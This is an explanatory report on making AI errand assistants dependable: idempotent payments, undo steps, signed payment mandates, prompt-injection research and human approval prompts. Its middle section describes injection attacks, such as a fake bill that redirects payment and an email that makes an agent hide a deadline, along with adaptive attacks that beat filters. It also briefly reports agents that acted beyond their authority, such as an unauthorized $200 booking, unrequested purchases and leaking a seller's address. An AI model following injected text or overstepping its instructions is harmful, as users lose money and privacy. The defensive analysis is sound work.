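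If the connection drops before the bank's reply arrives, a retry might pay the bill twice, because the first payment may already have gone through. An idempotency key is a label that makes the retry safe. The scaffold creates the label before the first attempt, stores it, and sends it with the payment request. The bank records the label with the result. If the same label arrives again, the bank returns the recorded result and moves no more money.

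OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which describes how ChatGPT passes a user's card details to a merchant's payment processor, includes a field for an idempotency key, which identifies retries of the same request. It also defines an error for a request that reuses a key with different details. If a retry used the same key but changed $84.20 to $842.00, it would produce an error instead of a second instruction. The key covers the request for a payment token, and the token is valid for one purchase.

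The scaffold has to create the key once for each bill. If it created a new key for each attempt, the bank would treat the attempts as separate payments. A key built from the utility's name, the customer number and the billing period also prevents a second payment when a user forgets the first request and asks again the next morning. Payment services may not keep old keys forever, so the scaffold should also keep its own list of paid bills. If Muse's double hotel reservation came from a retry, a key that the hotel's booking system recognized would have prevented it.

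A bank's first reply may also fall short of confirming payment, since "accepted" can mean only that the payment has joined a queue. Before the assistant reports success, the scaffold should therefore check the account again for an $84.20 payment to the utility with the right reference number. If the payment is complete, the assistant can report that the bill is paid. If it is pending, the assistant should report that. If it isn't listed, the correct status is "unknown" rather than "failed", because the bank's list may be a few minutes out of date.

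It is safest for the scaffold itself to display the bank's payment status next to whatever the model writes. But the bank's records show only that the money left the account. Checking the balance on the utility's website would show whether the utility credited the payment to the right customer.

### The dental appointment

The same approach works for booking a dental appointment, although no payment is involved at first. The user asks for Friday morning, and the model chooses a practice, a type of appointment and a time. Code then checks the user's calendar for clashes, allowing time for travel.

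If the practice's booking system supports it, the scaffold next places a temporary hold on the 9:30 slot, perhaps for ten minutes. Nobody else can take the slot while code compares its date, time and branch with the request. The scaffold then confirms the booking, using one idempotency key for every attempt, and reads the appointment back from the practice's system before adding it to the calendar. If the assistant crashes before confirming, the hold expires and frees the slot.

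A free-cancellation window limits the harm much as a spending limit does. If the practice charges for cancellations within 24 hours, the scaffold can block bookings less than, say, three days ahead unless the user asks for one. That gives the user two days to notice a mistake and cancel without a fee. The scaffold should also cap the number of holds, since each one keeps a slot from other patients. Resy reportedly suspended an Instinct user's account after very many reservation attempts.

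Many small practices take bookings only by telephone. Gemini can make such calls, but a receptionist can't use an idempotency key and may not offer a hold. The closest substitutes are asking the receptionist to repeat the date and time, and waiting for a text message that confirms them.

### Undoing a mistake

Some mistakes will get past every check, so it matters whether anyone can reverse them. A single database can discard an unfinished change as if it had never happened. But a bank, a utility and a dental practice keep separate records, so software that deals with all three has to rely on compensating actions, which offset earlier ones by, for example, refunding a payment or cancelling a booking.

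A compensating action rarely restores everything. If an assistant pays the $84.20 twice, the utility can refund the second payment, but the refund may take several days, and the account may become overdrawn in the meantime. The refund request can also fail or go out twice, so it needs its own idempotency key.

The order of the steps often determines whether an assistant can undo a change that fails partway. To move an appointment from the 12th to the 19th, it should book the new slot first and then cancel the old one. If the cancellation fails, the user has two appointments and can still give one up. If the assistant cancels first and the new booking fails, somebody else may already have taken the slot on the 12th. In general, the step that is hardest to reverse should come last, after everything that might fail.

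Some actions have no compensating action. An apology doesn't make the recipient forget an email, and no command could have made Usman forget Matt Robb's address after Muse gave it to him. A non-refundable hotel booking can be nearly as hard to undo. Money sent to a stranger may come back only if the stranger or their bank cooperates.

A delay can give the user time to cancel these actions. The scaffold can hold an outgoing email for five minutes. It can also schedule the electricity payment for the 14th, a day before it is due, and notify the user several days earlier. This works only if the user reads the notification, and it doesn't help with a concert ticket that may sell out in a minute.

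### Limits that others can check

When a spending limit exists only in the assistant's own scaffold, the utility and the bank receive a payment request but can't tell what the user approved. Payment mandates address this by recording the user's permission and its limits in a digitally signed document. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular text. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and verification would fail if somebody later changed $120 to $1,200.

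Google announced its scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account. It goes to the user's wallet provider, the merchant's payment processor and, where there is one, the card network. Either kind can be "open", setting limits for a future purchase, or "closed", approving one particular purchase.

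A user who wants the assistant to pay the electricity bill unattended would first approve a pair of open mandates. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a list of allowed payees, a maximum amount, a monthly frequency, a total budget and a range of dates. The model might draft a mandate that allows payments only to the electricity company, of up to $120 each, once a month for 12 months. The draft then appears on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and from which AP2 bars language models. The user approves the draft, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs it.

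When the $84.20 bill is ready, the utility signs a record of the charge. The assistant's software prepares closed mandates for that charge and signs them with a key that the open mandates identify. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number. The utility checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this charge before taking the money. The utility and the processor then return signed receipts.

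| Record | Who signs it | Who checks or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The charge for $84.20 | Utility | Assistant's software receives it; utility checks that the mandate matches it |
| Open mandates (the limits) | User, or the assistant's provider for the user | Utility (checkout); wallet provider, card network and payment processor (payment) |
| Closed mandates (this bill) | Assistant's software, or the user if present | The same companies as for the open mandates |
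| Receipts | Utility and its payment processor | Assistant's software; the wallet provider and card network also receive the payment receipt |

The utility's signature may be as useful for reliability as the user's, because it gives the scaffold an amount that comes from the utility rather than from the model's reading of an email. But the utility has to take part in the scheme, and AP2 is designed for merchants with checkouts, not for companies that email statements.

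The wallet provider can't do every check, because its mandate contains only a fingerprint of the charge, a short code computed from the full record. If the assistant entered $48.20, the wallet provider could confirm that the amount was below $120 but couldn't tell that it was wrong. The utility and its processor would have to notice the difference.

The "user's" signature may also come from the company that provides the assistant, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements. In one, the signature relies on a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the user. In the other, the company shows the user the mandate and signs it with its own key. The second arrangement is simpler, but the merchant and the wallet provider must trust the company to have obtained the user's consent. The user's bank may receive a signal that an agent was involved,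 but AP2 doesn't require the bank to check the mandate.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from misleading a model, so its *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every model as a potential attacker and leaves the checking to ordinary code. To prevent double payments, an assistant that has used an open mandate can't use it again until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. The scaffold must also keep the model from altering these receipts. Wallet providers may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to, so some of the protection still depends on the assistant's own software.

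Taken literally, this rule would block January's payment of a monthly bill because December's had succeeded. The monthly limit is presumably an exception, although the specification doesn't state this. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but a mandate for 12 monthly bills has to last about a year. The documentation therefore advises developers to let users see and manage their active mandates.

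### Tokens for a single purchase

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) relies more on the company behind the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time based on what the user has chosen to buy in ChatGPT. It sends these with the card details to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant, who uses it to collect the payment.

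For an $84.20 bill, the token would name the utility and the checkout session and allow a charge up to the checkout total. The *Delegated Payment Spec* has only one type of allowance, "one_time", so a user couldn't approve a year of bills with one allowance. The model can't raise the limit later, because the processor enforces it.

OpenAI signs the request to the processor, but the specification has no field for the user's signature. The processor can confirm that the request came from OpenAI and that the charge is within the limits, but neither it nor the merchant can independently confirm that the user approved the purchase. A user-signed AP2 mandate would let them confirm this. The merchant's own servers still validate each order and decide whether to accept it, according to Worldline, a payment processor.

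Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token as a limited reference to a payment method that expires and never reveals the card number. An example request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* specifies the seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry time.

The card networks have similar tokens that work with more sellers. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Viraj Gupta, a Stripe product head, explains that Stripe gets a token from Mastercard or Visa and shares it with the agent. The agent can use the token at any seller that accepts both agent payments and that network's cards, and the network handles verification and authorization. Gupta describes the token as "scoped to the customer's intent", but it can enforce only the parts of that intent that someone has turned into limits, such as an amount or an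 expiry date.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol attaches a signed identity to an agent's web requests, according to Eco, which publishes guides to such protocols. This lets a merchant check whose agent is making the request, which an AP2 mandate doesn't establish. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google to work alongside AP2, records what the user authorized. Merchants may eventually need both kinds of evidence, because a well-known agent can still exceed its instructions.

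### Who has adopted the schemes?

By late 2026, many large companies had announced support for at least one scheme. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) website lists OpenAI as the first AI platform to implement ACP and Stripe as the first compatible payment processor. Two other payment processors, Worldline and Adyen, publish instructions for connecting to ACP. In March, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that Affirm and Klarna, which let shoppers pay in installments, were using Stripe's tokens.

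Support from payment companies has not always led to use by merchants. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout launched alongside ACP, but according to Eco, OpenAI retired it in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live with it. The protocol continued, and its developers released a new version in April.

Also in April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review and develop both. American Express and PayPal also backed the effort, but supporting a future standard does not mean that these companies process payments under AP2 today.

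The card networks kept adding partners in the autumn. Mastercard reached agreements with OpenAI and Tencent, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese telephone company, was connecting its mobile data service for travelers to Mastercard Agent Pay, according to PYMNTS's *Rakuten Teams With Mastercard to Power Agentic Commerce* (2026). In late November, PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa had released Visa CLI, a new version of its wallet for agents.

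Such announcements show which companies are building connections, but not how many payments agents make through them or how many go wrong. In late October, merchants and payment processors were still preparing for purchases with tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised merchants not to wait for a single standard to win, because probably none will. An assistant may have to support several standards, and for now it will encounter many businesses that support none.

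### Clicking through a website instead

With those businesses, an assistant often has to use a website made for people. This lets it deal with almost any company, but the scaffold can no longer run most of its checks. A payment tool call has a field for the amount, which code can compare with the limit. On a website, the action may be a click on a button marked "Continue", and code can't easily tell whether the click opens another page or sends $84.20.

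Ordinary web forms also have no standard place for an idempotency key, so if the assistant submits a form again, it may pay the bill again. The confirmation is a page of text or a picture that the model must interpret, and misread pictures caused most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam. If the utility moves a button or adds an offer to the payment page, a payment that worked last month may fail. A structured interface can also change, but version numbers and error messages make the change easier to detect.

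Structured interfaces also have faults. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the short example beneath the definition gives the limit as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A longer example on the same page follows the definition, with a limit of 20000 for a $199 purchase. If one company's software wrote a $120 limit as 12000 cents and another's read it as dollars, the limit would become $12,000. Developers can catch this kind of fault by testing a few payments just above and below the limit, and it won't return once they fix it.

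A developer can also combine the two approaches by having the assistant browse the utility's website to find the bill and then pay through a structured payment tool. If the website accepts only cards, the assistant can enter a virtual card number that works once, only for that utility, and for no more than $120. The card company then enforces the limit even if the model misreads a page.

### Valid, authorized and still wrong

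Checks of this kind can't detect a valid, authorized payment that isn't what the user meant. A user who moved last month might want to pay the bill for the new apartment, but the assistant pays the one for the old apartment. Both accounts could be with the same utility and on the saved list, and both bills could be below $120. The amount would match the bill, the bank would make one payment, and checking the account again would confirm it. Similarly, an assistant could book a routine check-up on a free Friday morning for someone who wanted the dentist to look at a painful tooth.

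AP2's signed mandates address errors that happen after the user signs, such as a payment above the limit. The documentation presents this signed permission as a direct answer to agent error and hallucination, but the model usually writes the mandate, and the specification leaves open how the model works out what the user wants. The signature proves that the user approved the text, but the text may not express what they had in mind.

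The protocol has some protection against misunderstandings. Before an unattended purchase, the assistant must tell the user what it thinks they want and get their approval. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can also bring the user back to confirm the details. Both measures work only if somebody notices the problem. A user who sees "Electricity, up to $120 a month" may well approve it without checking which apartment it is for.

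The security guidance also claims that the limits keep the worst-case "financial and logical impacts" strictly bounded even if the model makes a poor choice. That is reasonable for the money leaving the account, provided that everyone enforces the limits, but less convincing for other consequences. If the assistant pays the old apartment's bill for several months and ignores the new one, the utility may cut off power at the new address even though every payment stayed within its limit.

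## What happens when a web page or email gives the assistant instructions?

Most payment errors are accidents, but a criminal could cause one deliberately by emailing the user a fake electricity bill that contains an instruction for the assistant to send the money to a different account. This is called prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in a web page, email or file for instructions from its user.

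The utility's automatic payment service doesn't have this weakness because it reads the balance as a number, and nothing printed on the bill can change what the program does next. A model receives the user's request and the text of the bill together. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection* that this input is a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in it marks one part as the developer's standing instructions. A scaffold can label where an email begins and ends, but the labels are tokens too. The model has only learned to give them weight, and an attacker can imitate them.

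The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarizes one of those inboxes. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose.

### Attackers search for the rare failure

A household can learn something from an assistant's average error rate on ordinary bills because utilities don't design their bills to confuse assistants. But an attacker can open an account with the same assistant, try hundreds of versions of a message with little to lose from the failures, and send other people only the version that works.

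If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 5% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63% chance within 200. Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through the screen. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, but it would have been almost 100% if the attempts had been independent.

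*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user misses the deadline.

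Contestants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the researchers reran a sample of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. A user who receives one of these attacks therefore faces a far higher risk than 0.5%. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, and one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

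The contest made attacks easier in some ways, because contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to cause. A criminal usually wouldn't have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one message to the agent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones resist the same kinds of attack better.

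### Training and filters

Developers train models to prioritize a user's request over outside text. They also add filters, which are separate classifiers that look for attacks. Some filters check incoming text before the model acts on it, and others check the model's tool calls before the calls run.

Such defenses can look much better in tests than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones. The paper's adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defense, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

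Two defenses that used extra wording to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model that Meta had trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. In a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

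These results show that a low score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. They don't give a failure rate for today's assistants, because the researchers attacked older models and used a great deal of computing power. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar result, with attacks that got past all eight defenses tested.

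Training on more attacks may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which this left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes, so it gives the model little new to learn from.

Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attacks, which most criminals will probably try first. But many successful injections look like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless email.

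### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures in its system cards, which are reports on each model's abilities and risks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in tests from the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. In each case the model reasoned before acting.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, no injection filters | Fable 5.1, with filters | Opus 5, no injection filters | Opus 5, with filters |
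|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Using a computer through the screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

The two programming rows use the same 40 scenarios and the same attacker, Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public contest. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%, although the model had not changed. With filters on, the stronger version still found at least one successful attack in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had practiced on the scenarios used for scoring. A real attacker would rarely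 have that advantage and might also be detected after repeated attempts.

The Fable 5.1 results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. In the stronger test, a separate filter for cybersecurity requests sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be less resistant than that suggests, since the filter probably diverted the requests that looked most like hacking.

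Of these tests, web browsing is the closest to everyday errands. With incoming and outgoing filters both on, none of the 1,100 attempts against either model succeeded. But testers had developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or their filters. Even for attacks of the same kind, after zero successes in 110 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.7% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

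Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark built from attacks collected in its contests. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of beating Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance of beating Opus 5. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The figure for Opus 5 in Anthropic's July card was 2.0%, before Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic began running the test with its general safety filters on. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Fable 5.1's successor.

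Tests by other researchers, mostly on older models, find higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of individual runs by agents with no added defenses. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs, more often than the much smaller and less capable GPT-5-Nano, which failed in 8.4%. *LivePI* (2026) compared hostile text arriving by different routes. Attacks by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks through group chats worked on every model tested, so an assistant that copes well with hostile email may still be easy to mislead in a chat.

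### Keeping the plan away from the email

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a defense that doesn't depend on anyone recognizing an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reading model extracts facts from outside text but can't call any tools. Ordinary code then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

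For the electricity bill, the program might find the utility's latest message, use the reading model to extract the amount due, and pay that amount to the saved payee. The hostile line in the fake bill reaches only the reading model, which can't add a step to the program.

An attacker could still corrupt the facts that the reading model returns. If the program took the account number from the email, it would carry out the intended step but use the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and code checks the labels before each tool call. A developer could allow the amount to come from an email but require the account number to come from the user's list. The labels can also stop the contents of a private message from going to a stranger.

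According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable performance on the tasks. Several of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on AgentDojo, but they relied on a model to resist or detect hostile text, whereas CaMeL's final check is ordinary code. Rewording an attack doesn't change the label on an account number, so an attacker would have to find a gap in the rules instead.

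This design can't handle some tasks. If a user asks the assistant to "do whatever the dentist's email says", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email. A first payment to a new company has a similar problem, because the account number may appear only on the invoice. The assistant has to hand such tasks back to the user or relax the rule that protects the user. Someone also has to write a rule for each tool, and rules that are too strict will block ordinary requests.

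CaMeL also can't guarantee that the reading model's output is accurate. Hostile text could make the model return an inflated amount, which only a spending limit or a comparison with the utility's own figure would catch. The text could also make the model omit an urgent message from a summary, since that requires no forbidden tool call.

### Private data, outside text and the power to act

A simpler rule is that no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and the ability to send data or change things outside its own system. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can exploit it by writing a message that instructs the agent to find private data and send it away. Removing any one of the three prevents this, because the agent then has nothing private to leak, can't send it anywhere, or never reads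 the attacker's message.

An ordinary email assistant has all three almost from the start, because a mailbox is private and anyone can write to it. Muse also had all three on Facebook Marketplace, so a dishonest buyer could have deliberately tried to get the seller's address.

Developers can follow the rule by splitting the work between agents. One agent might search the web for dentists without access to the mailbox, while another books the appointment using only the practice's name and a time. For the electricity bill, the scaffold could show the agent only messages from the utility's verified address, though that fails if a criminal takes over the utility's email account. The rule also doesn't prevent every harm, since an agent with no private data could still follow a web page's instruction to book the wrong appointment. Many of the errands people most want to delegate need all three,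 so developers often add the user's approval as a final check.

### Can developers solve the problem completely?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was optimistic about the July browsing results, in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios with filters on. It noted that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic did not claim a complete solution in that system card and warned that fixed sets of attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Two months later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against the same model in every programming scenario.

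In the contest paper, researchers including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep outside text away from its decisions. Nasr and colleagues add that testing can never prove a defense secure, because failing to find a working attack doesn't show that none exists. Developers can give a firmer guarantee about particular actions. If only the user can add a payee, and ordinary code enforces that, the assistant can't send the $84.20 to a new account even when a fake bill completely misleads the model.

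## When should the assistant ask a person first?

Spending limits and payee lists stop many wrong payments, but some mistakes, such as paying the bill for the user's old apartment, break no rule. The usual last safeguard is to ask the user before acting. This takes the user's time, and it prevents harm only if the user notices the mistake.

### A rule for asking

Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, and a wrong action costs L dollars. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user catches a share d of the errors, so the expected loss falls to p(1 − d)L, but the question costs c in time and attention. Asking pays when p(1 − d)L + c is less than pL, which simplifies to

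p × d × L > c

For example, an assistant might be about to book a restaurant table with a $200 cancellation fee, like the one Instinct reportedly booked without authorization. If the user would catch 80% of wrong bookings and the interruption costs 50 cents (a minute for someone who values their time at $30 an hour), asking pays when

p > 0.50 / (0.8 × 200) = 0.0031

An assistant that gets more than about 0.3% of such bookings wrong, or one in 320, should therefore ask.

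Whether the assistant should ask first depends partly on how easily a mistake can be undone, because that changes L. If the restaurant allows free cancellation until the day before, and the user would notice nine mistakes in ten by then, the average loss per mistake falls from $200 to $20, and the threshold rises to about 3%. For a $10,000 transfer that can't be recovered, the threshold falls to 0.006%, or one error in 16,000.

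Developers often don't know p. Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, and a developer would need about 960 bookings without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the 0.3% threshold. But p matters only for moderately important actions. Nobody is likely to run the 48,000 trials that would justify sending $10,000 without asking, so the assistant should always ask before doing that. It can add a private calendar entry without asking, because the user can delete it in a second.

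### Do people read what they approve?

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and evidence on real users suggests it is often far too high. Most of this evidence comes from programming, where agents have been in use the longest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people supervise Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked before each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

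Anthropic infers that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This can work for a 20-minute programming job, but a payment goes through before anyone can interrupt it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still receive prompts approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

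The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because more than four-fifths of testers missed the command even early on. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

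The catch rate has a large effect on the rule:

| Share of errors the person catches | Asking pays above this error rate ($200 loss) | Asking pays above this error rate ($20 loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed) | 0.3% | 3% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.8% | 18% |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 5% | 50% |

Acting without asking can be unsafe even when the threshold for asking is high. If an assistant gets 5% of $200 bookings wrong, the expected loss is $10 per booking, and asking a person who catches 5% of errors saves only 50 cents. The developer then needs a different safeguard, or should leave the booking to the user.

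Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, long predates AI assistants. The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which the aid sometimes failed to report a problem. People using the aid missed 41% of those problems, while people without it missed 3%.

A similar change may be happening among programmers who review AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while the average number of comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the AI-written code improved, because they had no direct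 measure of its quality.

### Approving actions, setting rules and approving plans

Many approval prompts give people little to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products ask only "Allow this action?", while others show a raw command that most people can't interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

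A useful payment prompt would show the payee, the amount to be paid and the amount the utility says is due. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action can be undone, with stronger warnings if it can't.

Even with clear prompts, people approve many actions they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

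One group of people approved or refused every action. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions but also refused about 6% of the actions that the tasks required, and the simple rule for asking does not account for these mistaken refusals. For a second group, a model approved eight actions itself and sent people the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, so receiving fewer prompts did not make people noticeably more careful, at least in such a short session.

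A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The first group approved 40%.

Part of that difference arises because people who chose "never" received no prompts, so the more permissive people were left to answer. But this can't explain the result for the lounge pass. Of the 31 people who received a prompt for it, 19 approved. Even if the other four members of the group had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the first group. Still, not every approval was a mistake. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and nobody was spending their own money.

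People look at plans more critically than at individual prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual prompts. Users probably reject some plans because they changed their minds, so the 39% figure doesn't show how many errors people catch.

An agent also writes its plan before it has learned most of the facts. "Find the electricity bill and pay it" is a good plan whether the agent later enters $84.20 or $842.00. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with developers, found that some judged the finished work by how good the plan looked. Reviewing a plan is a good way to correct a misunderstood goal, but a person still needs to check a payment once the amount is known.

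### Reviewing the work afterwards

Reviewing finished work lets the agent run without interruption, but it comes too late to stop a bad email from being sent, and people miss many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well employees of a large technology company caught an agent's errors. In one task, 12 people used an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten got a wrong answer, even though they could watch the agent and correct it.

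The researchers then designed a display that listed each task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and the evidence for both. Twelve other people judged finished work with the old display and the new one. They were right 73% of the time with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. Judging by the published averages, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with each display. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

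Better explanations can therefore reassure people without helping them find mistakes. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how 36 people overseeing a programming agent were similarly confident but missed hidden defects because they ran only generic checks.

### Does checking cancel the benefit of delegating?

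People delegate errands to save time, so an assistant that keeps asking questions may not be worth using. Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that human review of every command becomes the bottleneck when agents work for hours or several run at once. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that frequent or rushed approval requests can make the reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and concludes that asking too often can reduce safety. An attacker could flood a reviewer with requests to get a harmful one approved.

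How much time delegation saves depends on the task and the kind of check. If paying an electricity bill by hand takes five minutes and approving the payment takes one, delegation saves four minutes. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people took almost four minutes on average to check a finished result, which would reduce the saving to about one minute. But Yan's first group answered all 18 prompts in an average of 142 seconds, about eight seconds each.

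The objection therefore applies much more strongly to approving every command in a long programming job than to answering one well-timed question before a payment. Few actions need such a question. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its developer service were irreversible, so asking about only those would mean one question per 125 actions. The share may be higher for errands, since about half of the calls came from software work.

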